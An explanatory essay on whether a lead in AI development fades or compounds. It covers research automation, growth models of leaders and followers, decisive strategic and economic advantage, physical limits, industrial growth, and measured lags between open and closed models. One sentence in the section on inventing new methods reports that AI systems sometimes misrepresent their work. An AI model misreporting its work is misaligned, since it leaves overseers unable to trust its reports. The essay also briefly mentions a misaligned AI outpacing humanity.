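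If METR is roughly right, its findings are also some evidence about a, the effect of extra research labour when compute does not grow any faster. In a July note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implies. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, then under a standard model each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

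If all progress came from software, a would be ln 1.7/ln 2.8, or about 0.5. If half came from growth in compute, which did not speed up, software progress must have sped up by a factor of about 2.4, and a would be about 0.85. At r = 1.5 the threshold is 0.67, between the two. The calculation is crude and assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a human-written one, but it shows that the present evidence is close to the threshold.

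Davidson similarly reads the findings as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but not as a test of the more moderate view that compute would limit research to several times its present pace. Davidson finds the moderate view more plausible.

### Whether AI can invent new methods

Full automation also requires AI to do the parts of research that are hardest to score. METR's November tests included some of these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

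Other results are mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an early automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. On one AI safety problem, AI systems working autonomously found better solutions than human experts. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes misrepresent their work.

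A company can still speed up its research considerably by having AI do the engineering while people supply the ideas, and METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with that. But the supply of human ideas then limits the pace, and the threshold for full automation does not yet apply.

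## Two developers on the same accelerating path

If AI research keeps speeding itself up, a follower can fall much further behind in capability while its lag in time stays the same. The simplest case is two developers on exactly the same path, one ahead of the other, with no copying between them.

### A steady lag and a growing ratio

In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson models accelerating growth with a hyperbolic equation:

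**Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

Y is the level at time t, Y₀ is the starting level, and k sets the pace. Davidson applies the equation to national output, but it can also describe capability. It implies a percentage growth rate of k × Y, so a developer that is twice as capable has twice the percentage growth rate.

Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, and time is measured in years. At first, the leader grows by 2% a year and the follower by 1%.

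| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 50 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 50 |

The lag stays at fifty years because the follower passes through the same levels as the leader at the same speed. But the leader makes more and more progress in fifty years. In this example's equation, the leader's level goes to infinity at time 50 and the follower's at time 100. The ratio gap at time t is (100 − t)/(50 − t), which is the time the follower has left divided by the time the leader has left. At time 49 the ratio is 51.

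The same calculation works if the unit of time is a hundredth of a year instead of a year. The lag would then be six months, and the leader's capability would at first double about every four months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizons. The ratio gap would grow from 2 to 11 in under five and a half months.

A follower that starts closer, at 1.8, does much better for a while. It is less than six years behind, and at time 45 the ratio gap is only 2.1. The gap still grows without limit as the leader approaches time 50, so a smaller initial lead only postpones the problem. Copying, which the example leaves out, could remove the problem, as could an end to the acceleration.

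### Hoarded ideas and shared ones

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) models developers who do share some of what they learn. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought no single project could pull far ahead in a soft takeoff, since it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

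In the model, each research project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and everything that anyone has published. The project with the biggest hoard therefore leads, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. It also adds to its hoard slightly faster than its rivals add to theirs, so the gap grows. If having more ideas makes research faster, the gap grows faster still.

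Rivals can get hoarded ideas through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo doubted that leaking and spying would speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because people in ordinary companies and governments would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies in the American bomb project but still took four more years to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell anything for a while, because AI companies can run for years on money from investors or a parent company. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

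Rivals could pool their research to compete with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than forming a trade bloc, because AI progress relied heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would itself be another project with a commanding lead.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument, a confusion between leads measured in ideas and leads measured in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains access to 100 new ideas a year, the follower is a year behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and a lead of 100 ideas is only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader must hoard ten times as many ideas.

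Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a slip road onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the hyperbolic example again, in which each developer relies on its own discoveries. If 90% of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance between them grows only a little while their speed rises a lot, so the gap in seconds shrinks. For example, if the cars go from 10 metres a second and 30 metres apart to 30 metres a second and 40 metres apart, the gap falls from three seconds to about 1.3.

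The ratio gap can shrink too. Suppose both developers can draw on 1,000 shared ideas and the leader has another 100 that it keeps to itself, giving a ratio of 1.1. If the shared pool then grows to 10,000 while the leader's private ideas only double to 200, the ratio falls to 1.02. The share of the leader's progress that comes from its own unshared work therefore matters at least as much as how fast the whole field is moving. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

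The point about leaks is also only partly right. A follower whose AI is nearly as good as the leader's can use it to study the leader's products and published results, and copying may then speed up almost as much as discovery. Human engineers could not speed up copying that much. The diffusion rate could therefore collapse if the leader's AI has become much better at research and the follower's has not, which is when the follower most needs to copy.

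### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson's essay applies the hyperbolic equation to whole economies. Today a country can turn its output into more workers only very slowly. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce still more output. Growth would then accelerate, and the largest economy would grow fastest. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

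A modest economic lead could become very large even if both countries follow the same accelerating path. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country with an economy 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's, or more than 99% of the two combined. The leader could reach this position without attacking anyone, though Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

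Trade is one obstacle, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The largest trading bloc would therefore pull ahead, and it need not include the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to pull ahead without trading with the others.

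He thinks leadership in AI might get it there. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 72%. The same rise would give China two thirds. This is weak evidence, since Britain started from almost nothing and took four centuries. But a bloc would not need such a large increase, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about half of world output.

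No country is self-sufficient. A country that cut itself off from trade would have to rediscover, for example, everything known to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if output were doubling every year or faster, the loss would soon be recovered. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

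Much here depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output. If its output falls to a third of that level while everyone else's falls only to two thirds, the leader has 20 units against their 27 or so, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it. A leader that depended on a few foreign suppliers for its chips would be taking a serious risk.

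Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, although it revealed little more than that the approach worked and how performance rose with computing time. Customers can train their own models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use. Foreigners can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

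Ordinary business would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling abroad. They might, for example, sell their systems to German manufacturers and tell German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. The American company would have no reason to consider how the sale reduced America's share of future output. To stop the spread, Washington would have to forbid many profitable deals, and Chinese companies might then take the customers.

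The remaining objection is that the first breakaway would set a precedent for others. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the rest of their group, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer not to start. Davidson replies that members might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that no smaller group would share, or use AI to make binding promises. A single country also has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away. The objection is therefore much weaker for one country than for an alliance, whose members have no government above them.

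Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. He is unsure whether diffusion would make even a determined attempt fail.

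Davidson also thinks a single company could conceivably overtake the rest of the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories, and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, would have to double them every month to overtake everyone else (nine doublings make $512 trillion). Davidson at first thought such fast growth unlikely, because he expected doublings to take about a year once AI could do all human work. He later found it more plausible, because the company's AI might be far better than that by the time the nine months began. A company could refuse sales that help its rivals more easily than a country could, but its own government would have strong reasons to intervene.

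### Adding a ceiling

No real technology follows the hyperbolic equation to infinity. If capability in the earlier example cannot rise above 20, the leader reaches that level at time 45 and stops, while the follower keeps accelerating.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 | 25 |
| 85 | 20 | 6.67 | 3 | 10 |
| 90 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
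| 95 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The follower catches up in year 95 without copying anything, but the leader is at least twice as capable for the first 90 years and at least six times as capable from year 40 to year 70. The ratio of their capabilities narrows at a steady pace, but the follower gains half of its final capability in the last five years.

A higher ceiling makes the peak gap worse without making the wait much longer. In this example, the ratio gap peaks at one more than half the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 20 to 200 would raise the peak from 11 to 101, but the leader would reach the ceiling only four and a half years later. The follower would still take another fifty years, because its wait after the leader stops depends on its original lag.

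Copying can produce a similar rise and fall. In the growth model in *Innovation and Inequality in a Small World* (Lindner and Strulik, 2017), countries learn from those they exchange knowledge with. World inequality increases after the first countries industrialise, then declines in relative terms as the knowledge spreads through the network. So a follower might be able to catch up before the leader stops advancing. But the colonial empires did most of their conquering while the gap was wide, and what happened before it closed mattered a great deal to the people they conquered.

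### Where the limits might lie

Progress in AI can come from better software, better chips or more chips. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much progress each could yield. It measures progress in effective compute, which treats doubling software efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of chips.

Their estimate for software starts from the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, while they had projected 10^29 for training GPT-6. That leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement if each of the model's calculations is as useful as one of the brain's. Brains also learn less efficiently than physics allows, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains under biological constraints. Allowing for this multiplies the possible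 improvement by another 10^4 to 10^12. The total is between 10^9-fold and 10^17-fold, with a midpoint of 10^13.

The limits on hardware are more firmly grounded in physics. Chips of the current kind might do about 200 times as many calculations per unit of energy as they do now, and chips of any ordinary kind about three million times as many before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when the estimate appeared. Raising that share a hundredfold and covering much more of the Earth with solar panels would allow about 300,000 times as many chips.

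The table adds estimates from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) of how long each kind of progress takes to feed back into AI research, and how likely it is to keep accelerating on its own once AI does the work. The paper describes all these estimates as very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
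|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^13-fold | Training a model (months) | 50% |
| Better chips | 10^6-fold | Refitting factories and making the chips (many months) | 65% |
| More chips | 10^5-fold on Earth | Building factories (years) | 80% |

If these estimates are even roughly right, physical limits are too remote to keep a gap small. Diminishing returns could stop software much sooner, since returns to research, r, may fall below 1 long before software approaches its limit. The delays in the table could also set a minimum doubling time. Once doublings reach that minimum, growth becomes exponential again and the ratio gap stops widening.

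If capability takes at least three months to double, a six-month lag can never produce more than a four-fold gap, because the leader gets at most two doublings ahead. If the minimum is one month, the largest possible gap is 64-fold. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double in about a day. At that speed the leader would complete all 43 doublings of software progress within weeks and remain at that limit for the rest of the six months.

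Doubling time can be shorter than the three months or so that a leading model spends in training, because one training run can bring more than one doubling and developers can keep improving a finished model. Still, the training delay is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a lead of a few days decides the outcome.

Davidson and colleagues also describe a stop-and-start scenario, in which software improves about a thousandfold, stalls, and speeds up again only once AI has made chips better or more plentiful. A follower a few months behind could use the stall to catch up in software. It would still be behind overall if the leader had ten times as many chips, because the leader could run ten times as many copies of the same AI.

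### Factories, robots and energy

After a stall, the advantage would depend increasingly on industry. According to Davidson and colleagues, an explosion confined to software would give power to whoever owned the existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have leverage over it. If it required many more chips, it would also need mines, power stations and construction, which would favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

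Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. There is little point now in building many more factories, because nobody would be available to staff them. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. An economy that could make its own workers and reinvested everything could double its physical output about once a year with no new technology.

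This growth is exponential, so if both sides kept growing at the same rate, the leader's production would stay the same multiple of the follower's, even decades later. Binder points out that a two-year lead means four times the production. A six-month lead means 1.4 times. Unlike a lead in software, this advantage would not disappear when AI reached its ceiling. Binder's later and faster estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a doubling every four to eight months, would mean that a six-month lead gives 1.7 to 2.8 times the production.

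The early years would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double from today's level and two more to double again. During the first doubling, a country six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have only about 9% more electricity. Its lead in robots could be much larger, because robot production would start from almost nothing.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck of any sector with current technology. It calculates that growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil. Running everything on solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from under eleven months to about a year and a half, before allowing for construction time. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, but thought them unlikely to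 prevent fast growth altogether.

A country can also lose an industrial lead by consuming more than its rival. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything it produces and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. At the same rates, a country that reinvested half and had a six-month head start would lose its lead six months after its rival began. Real governments would not reinvest everything, because their citizens need to eat, but a modest difference in investment would have the same effect if it lasted long enough.

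Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. They may be more willing to hold down consumption and override objections to new mines and factories. A larger existing industrial base would also help, because if capacity doubled every year, a follower that began with twice the leader's capacity could start doubling a year later and still match it.

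Industrial growth on Earth must end too, when land, energy or the capacity to dispose of waste heat runs short. Followers could then catch up, unless the leader had already taken the resources they needed. Davidson considers how this could happen in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have an advantage that others could not overcome by learning. If a country produced 90% of world output when technology stopped improving, taking a proportionate 90% of the solar system's energy would be enough to make its lead permanent, when it would otherwise have closed.

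## A model in which leads either fade or compound

The example of two accelerating developers left out copying, and the Nelson–Phelps model left out self-improvement. Forethought considered both in its essay on outgrowing the world but could not determine which would outweigh the other. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) combines copying and self-improvement in one set of equations. Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, wanted to know when a head start in AGI would fade and when it would grow into lasting economic dominance.

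Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead in which the income gap keeps widening and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depends on the size of the lead, while Sytsma's concept depends on whether the lead is growing. A leader that is 30% richer therefore has a decisive economic advantage if its lead is compounding, but one that is ten times richer does not if the follower is catching up. The concept covers income, not military power, and a large enough outside shock could still end the advantage.

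### The gaps and how they feed one another

The model describes two blocs, which can be countries or alliances, and three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how much a unit of labour, human or AI, can produce. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI adds to each bloc's workforce. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.

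Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. Zero means parity, 0.7 is roughly a twofold gap and 4.6 a hundredfold one. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. A leader with a twofold advantage in technology and a threefold advantage in deployment would therefore have six times the follower's income.

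In simplified notation, the technology gap q changes as follows:

**dq/dt = φ + λ × q + β × u**

- φ is the head start, an extra advantage in research that lasts for a few months or years and then fades.
- λ × q is the effect of the technology gap on itself. If followers copy faster than the leader can use its better AI to pull away, λ is negative and this term shrinks the gap. If the leader's AI improves itself faster than followers can copy, λ is positive and the gap feeds itself.
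- β × u is learning by doing. Here u is the deployment gap, and a leader that uses more AI gains more data and experience with which to improve it.

If λ is −0.14 and nothing else affects the gap, the logarithm of the gap halves every five years, so a fourfold lead becomes twofold. If λ is +0.14, the logarithm doubles every five years, and a fourfold lead becomes sixteenfold.

The deployment gap has a similar equation. Leaving out its own temporary head start, it is

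**du/dt = ρ × q − δ × u**

Better AI is worth using more widely, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI increase its use. Meanwhile, followers also adopt AI, which closes the deployment gap at the rate δ.

### When a lead compounds

In the simplest case hardware is plentiful, investment responds at once, and the head start is over, so φ is zero. To find out whether the gaps grow or shrink, suppose both change at the same percentage rate s, so that dq/dt = s × q and du/dt = s × u. The deployment equation then gives u = ρ × q/(s + δ). Putting this into the technology equation gives

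**(s − λ) × (s + δ) = β × ρ**

Two values of s solve this equation. Their sum is λ − δ and their product is −λ × δ − β × ρ. The lead fades only if both values are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

**λ < δ and β × ρ < −λ × δ**

The second condition fails whenever λ is positive, because its right-hand side is then negative and β × ρ cannot be negative. If λ is negative, the first condition always holds, and the outcome depends only on whether deployment and learning reinforce each other faster than followers close the two gaps.

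Suppose followers close both gaps at 20% a year, so that λ is −0.2 and δ is 0.2. The lead compounds if β × ρ is above 0.04, for example if β and ρ are both just over 0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.3, s is 0.1 and the logarithm of the gap doubles every seven years, even though followers keep copying. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. Customers' use of a product helps its maker improve it, without any self-improving AI.

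Nobody knows how strong the flywheel would be. Sytsma had no evidence on β or ρ and let both range from 0 to 1. The upper values are extreme. With β at 0.9, a leader with twice its rival's deployment would improve its relative technology by almost 90% in a single year.

A flywheel also needs chips. Once the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, the hardware gap h takes the place of u in the technology equation, and income determines how fast the leader can add hardware:

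**dh/dt = μ × (q + h) − ε × h**

The sum q + h is now the income gap, μ is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware, and ε is the rate at which followers close the hardware gap. By the same reasoning as before, the lead compounds without self-improvement if

**β × μ > −λ × (ε − μ)**

Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to investing between 0.3% and 10% of national income a year in AI infrastructure. The low end is close to the world's recent spending on cloud computing, and the high end would resemble wartime mobilisation. If followers close the technology and hardware gaps at 15% a year and β is 0.5, the lead compounds once μ exceeds about 0.035. A chip shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because the leader has more money to spend on chips. The lead compounds slowly, however, and with μ at 0.05 it would take about twenty years to grow from twofold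 to fourfold.

Both loops also occur outside AI. British manufacturers in the nineteenth century learned by producing and reinvested their profits, yet Germany, the United States and Japan caught up. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says that Britain's lead spread abroad because the underlying dynamics favoured convergence. That was true of these three countries, but much less so of the many others whose use of each new technology fell further behind the West's.

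### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges and tracking the gaps over 20 simulated years. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment. The largest possible head start, two years at the maximum rate, would by itself put the leader about sevenfold ahead in technology. With slow investment, capital takes years to catch up with productivity, so an income gap opens more gradually.

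| Head start | Lead fades | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of runs regardless of the head start, because the conditions for fading in the model's equations do not include its size or length. A longer head start only lets a compounding gap grow larger within 20 years.

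In the remaining runs, which the table leaves out, the lead was compounding but was still less than a hundredfold. The leader's income in these runs averaged about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, a smaller gap than exists between many rich countries today.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ. In another 80, reinvestment in hardware drove the divergence. The flywheel alone drove it in only two, because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI usually runs short of hardware. Sytsma's article gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

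The 96% figure overstates how much self-improvement matters on its own. Sytsma counted every run with a positive λ as an intelligence explosion, including those in which λ was barely above zero and the other loops contributed much of the effect.

### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent the hundredfold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. One package of measures, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more infrastructure. The other, ecosystem containment, uses standards and procurement rules to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

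| Measures begun at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gap prevented, λ positive | Hundredfold gap prevented, λ negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial does badly against self-improvement partly because Sytsma assumed that it lowers λ by only 0.06. A λ of 0.30 would fall only to 0.24, and the gap would keep compounding. Measures that cut λ further would work more often. The 92.8% comes from only about eighty runs, but it makes sense because, without self-improvement, the lead depends on a chain of learning, income and investment, and denial weakens several links at once.

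Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits the self-improvement cases, in which strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it starts early enough. It fits the other cases less well, because when measures start at the same fivefold gap, stronger ones raise the success rate from 30% to 93%.

A follower can use denial only if the leader depends on it or its allies for something essential, such as the machines that make advanced chips. Colonies seldom had such leverage over an industrial power, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not keep it for long.

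### How much the assumptions decide

The shares of runs are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for λ. Sytsma drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is positive. A positive λ guarantees divergence regardless of hardware scarcity or the speed of investment, so more than three fifths of the runs diverged by assumption. The equations combine diffusion and self-improvement, but the value chosen for λ determines which is stronger.

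The results are more useful when split by the sign of λ. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5%). Someone who accepts Sytsma's other ranges but thinks λ has only a one in five chance of being positive should expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time, compared with 51% across all of Sytsma's runs.

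The limits on λ also come from different eras. Sytsma based the lower limit on studies of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, and the upper limit on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up AI software. The upper limit allows for some diffusion, since Sytsma assumed that only a quarter of the speed-up would become a lasting gap. But the range leaves out the possibility that AI also makes copying much faster.

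In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes much faster copying than Sytsma does, with an AI follower closing about 10.6% of the remaining gap every month. At that rate, half the gap closes in six and a half months, compared with 2.3 years at the fast end of Sytsma's range. The comparison is rough because the two models measure capability on different scales. Still, if Sytsma had extended the range for λ down to Gan's rate, about −1.28 a year, only 28% of the range would have been positive.

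The upper limit has a further problem. Sytsma's calculation estimates that the leader's technology would grow about 0.5 a year faster than the follower's, but in the equation λ multiplies the existing gap. With λ set to 0.5, a leader that was already twentyfold ahead (a logarithm of 3) would pull away at 1.5 a year, three times the rate that the calculation supports. When the leader is less than about 2.7 times ahead, the equation understates how fast it would pull away.

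Even a positive λ need not lead to unlimited divergence. Sytsma concedes in a footnote that if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, fewer leads would compound, and those that did could settle at a very large but finite gap. The Nelson–Phelps model has this property, and adding its copying term to the technology equation shows how large such a gap might be. Ignoring deployment, the ratio gap R stops widening when

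**λ × ln R = c × (R − 1)**

where c is the diffusion rate and λ now measures self-improvement before any copying. If λ is 0.3 and c is 4% a year, the leader ends up about 25 times as capable as the follower. If c is 20%, the ratio is only about 2.1, and if c is 30% or more, the gap closes completely. In Benhabib and Spiegel's version, where copying has a maximum speed, a large enough lead would still grow without limit.

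A hundredfold income gap within 20 years is also an extreme outcome. Starting from parity, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared an economy in which autonomous AI can replace workers and researchers with one in which AI only assists them. The economy with autonomous AI grew 3.8 points a year faster on average and was about 3.6 times as large as the other by 2045. Its growth advantage reached 25 points or more only where AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce.

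The 2026 model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Relaxing this assumption changes how fast an income gap opens but does not rule out a decisive economic advantage. Other simplifications are harder to fix. The two blocs do not trade goods, no third country can ally with the follower, and the parameters never change, so a positive λ stays positive for 20 years even if AI research gets much harder. The model also assumes that AI does what its owners want, so it applies to rival states or alliances but not to whether humanity could catch up with a misaligned AI.

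### Rival models

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Sytsma's report, but other recent models reach different conclusions about the same race. Gan adds the follower's own research, at speed a, to copying of the Nelson–Phelps kind, which closes a share c of the capability gap G each month. If the leader advances at a constant speed v, the gap changes by v − a − c × G a month, and it stops changing when

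**G = (v − a)/c**

A lead of any size therefore settles at a finite level. If the leader stops, copying slows as less remains to copy. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan's capability scale ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so it rules out unlimited divergence by assumption. Gan's copying rate is no better established than Sytsma's, because Gan chose it to match another group's judgement of how long catching up would take.

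*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) accounts for research getting harder. It divides how much an improvement in AI boosts later research by how much harder the next improvement is to find. Progress accelerates when this ratio is above 1, the same threshold as for the returns to research, r. The ratio falls below 1 as the remaining discoveries get harder, unless a new approach makes further progress possible. In Sytsma's terms, λ might be positive for only a few years.

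Burtsev's model also shows that AI can accelerate the whole field while the gap between developers shrinks. Suppose two similar developers each get a ratio of 0.8 from their own improvements and another 0.5 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone. For an advance they share, the ratios add to 1.3, so progress amplifies. For a difference between them, the 0.5 is subtracted, because the developer behind gains more from the leader than the leader gains from it. That leaves a ratio of 0.3, so the difference fades. Evidence that AI research is speeding itself up therefore does not show that the leader will pull away.

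*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the United States and China, contradicts Sytsma's expectation about autonomous AI. In the simulation, the United States keeps its lead in output while AI only helps people work. Once AI can produce independently, the number of AI agents matters more, and China may narrow the gap or overtake the United States by running more of them. To do so, China must expand its supply of agents quickly, which a hardware shortage could prevent in Sytsma's model.

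Some critics doubt that a leader's acceleration would leave followers behind. An article in Lawfare argues that it often helps them catch up, because knowledge leaks. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Whitfill makes a similar point about self-improvement. If OpenAI used each of its models to build the next, a fast follower could use the latest one to build a successor and take the lead. It would have spent far less on research, because it would not have paid to develop the earlier generations. This works only if the follower has access to the leader's best model and the leader cannot stop it from using that model to build a competitor. A leader that kept its best systems for its own researchers would block this route, making a positive λ more likely.

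## How far behind AI followers are

Sytsma and Gan both had to guess how fast followers in AI copy the leader. Nobody has measured that rate directly, but several organisations have measured the resulting lag between the best AI models and those behind them. Since 2024, nearly all their estimates have been between two and ten months. The followers in these estimates are all companies, not humanity as a whole.

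Many of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the models, while developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed models are American, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the one between China and the United States.

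### Counting back to the same score

The usual method is to take the follower's best score on some set of tests and look up when the leader's best public model first reached it. Like the lags that Comin and colleagues calculated for cars, the resulting lag measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The score gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

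"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Noisier scores therefore produce shorter lags. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's score from eight months earlier (150.0) but below that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier (153.5).

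*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses a different index and newer models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure, so American open-weight developers trailed Moonshot by about three months.

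Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until a better open model appears. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than lags averaged over time. A follower that released a model every three months, each 64 days behind at release, would be about 110 days behind on average.

A short lag can also hide a real difference in ability. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. But Llama had only passed the models that came before GPT-4o. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5, and no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

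### Why some tests hide the gap

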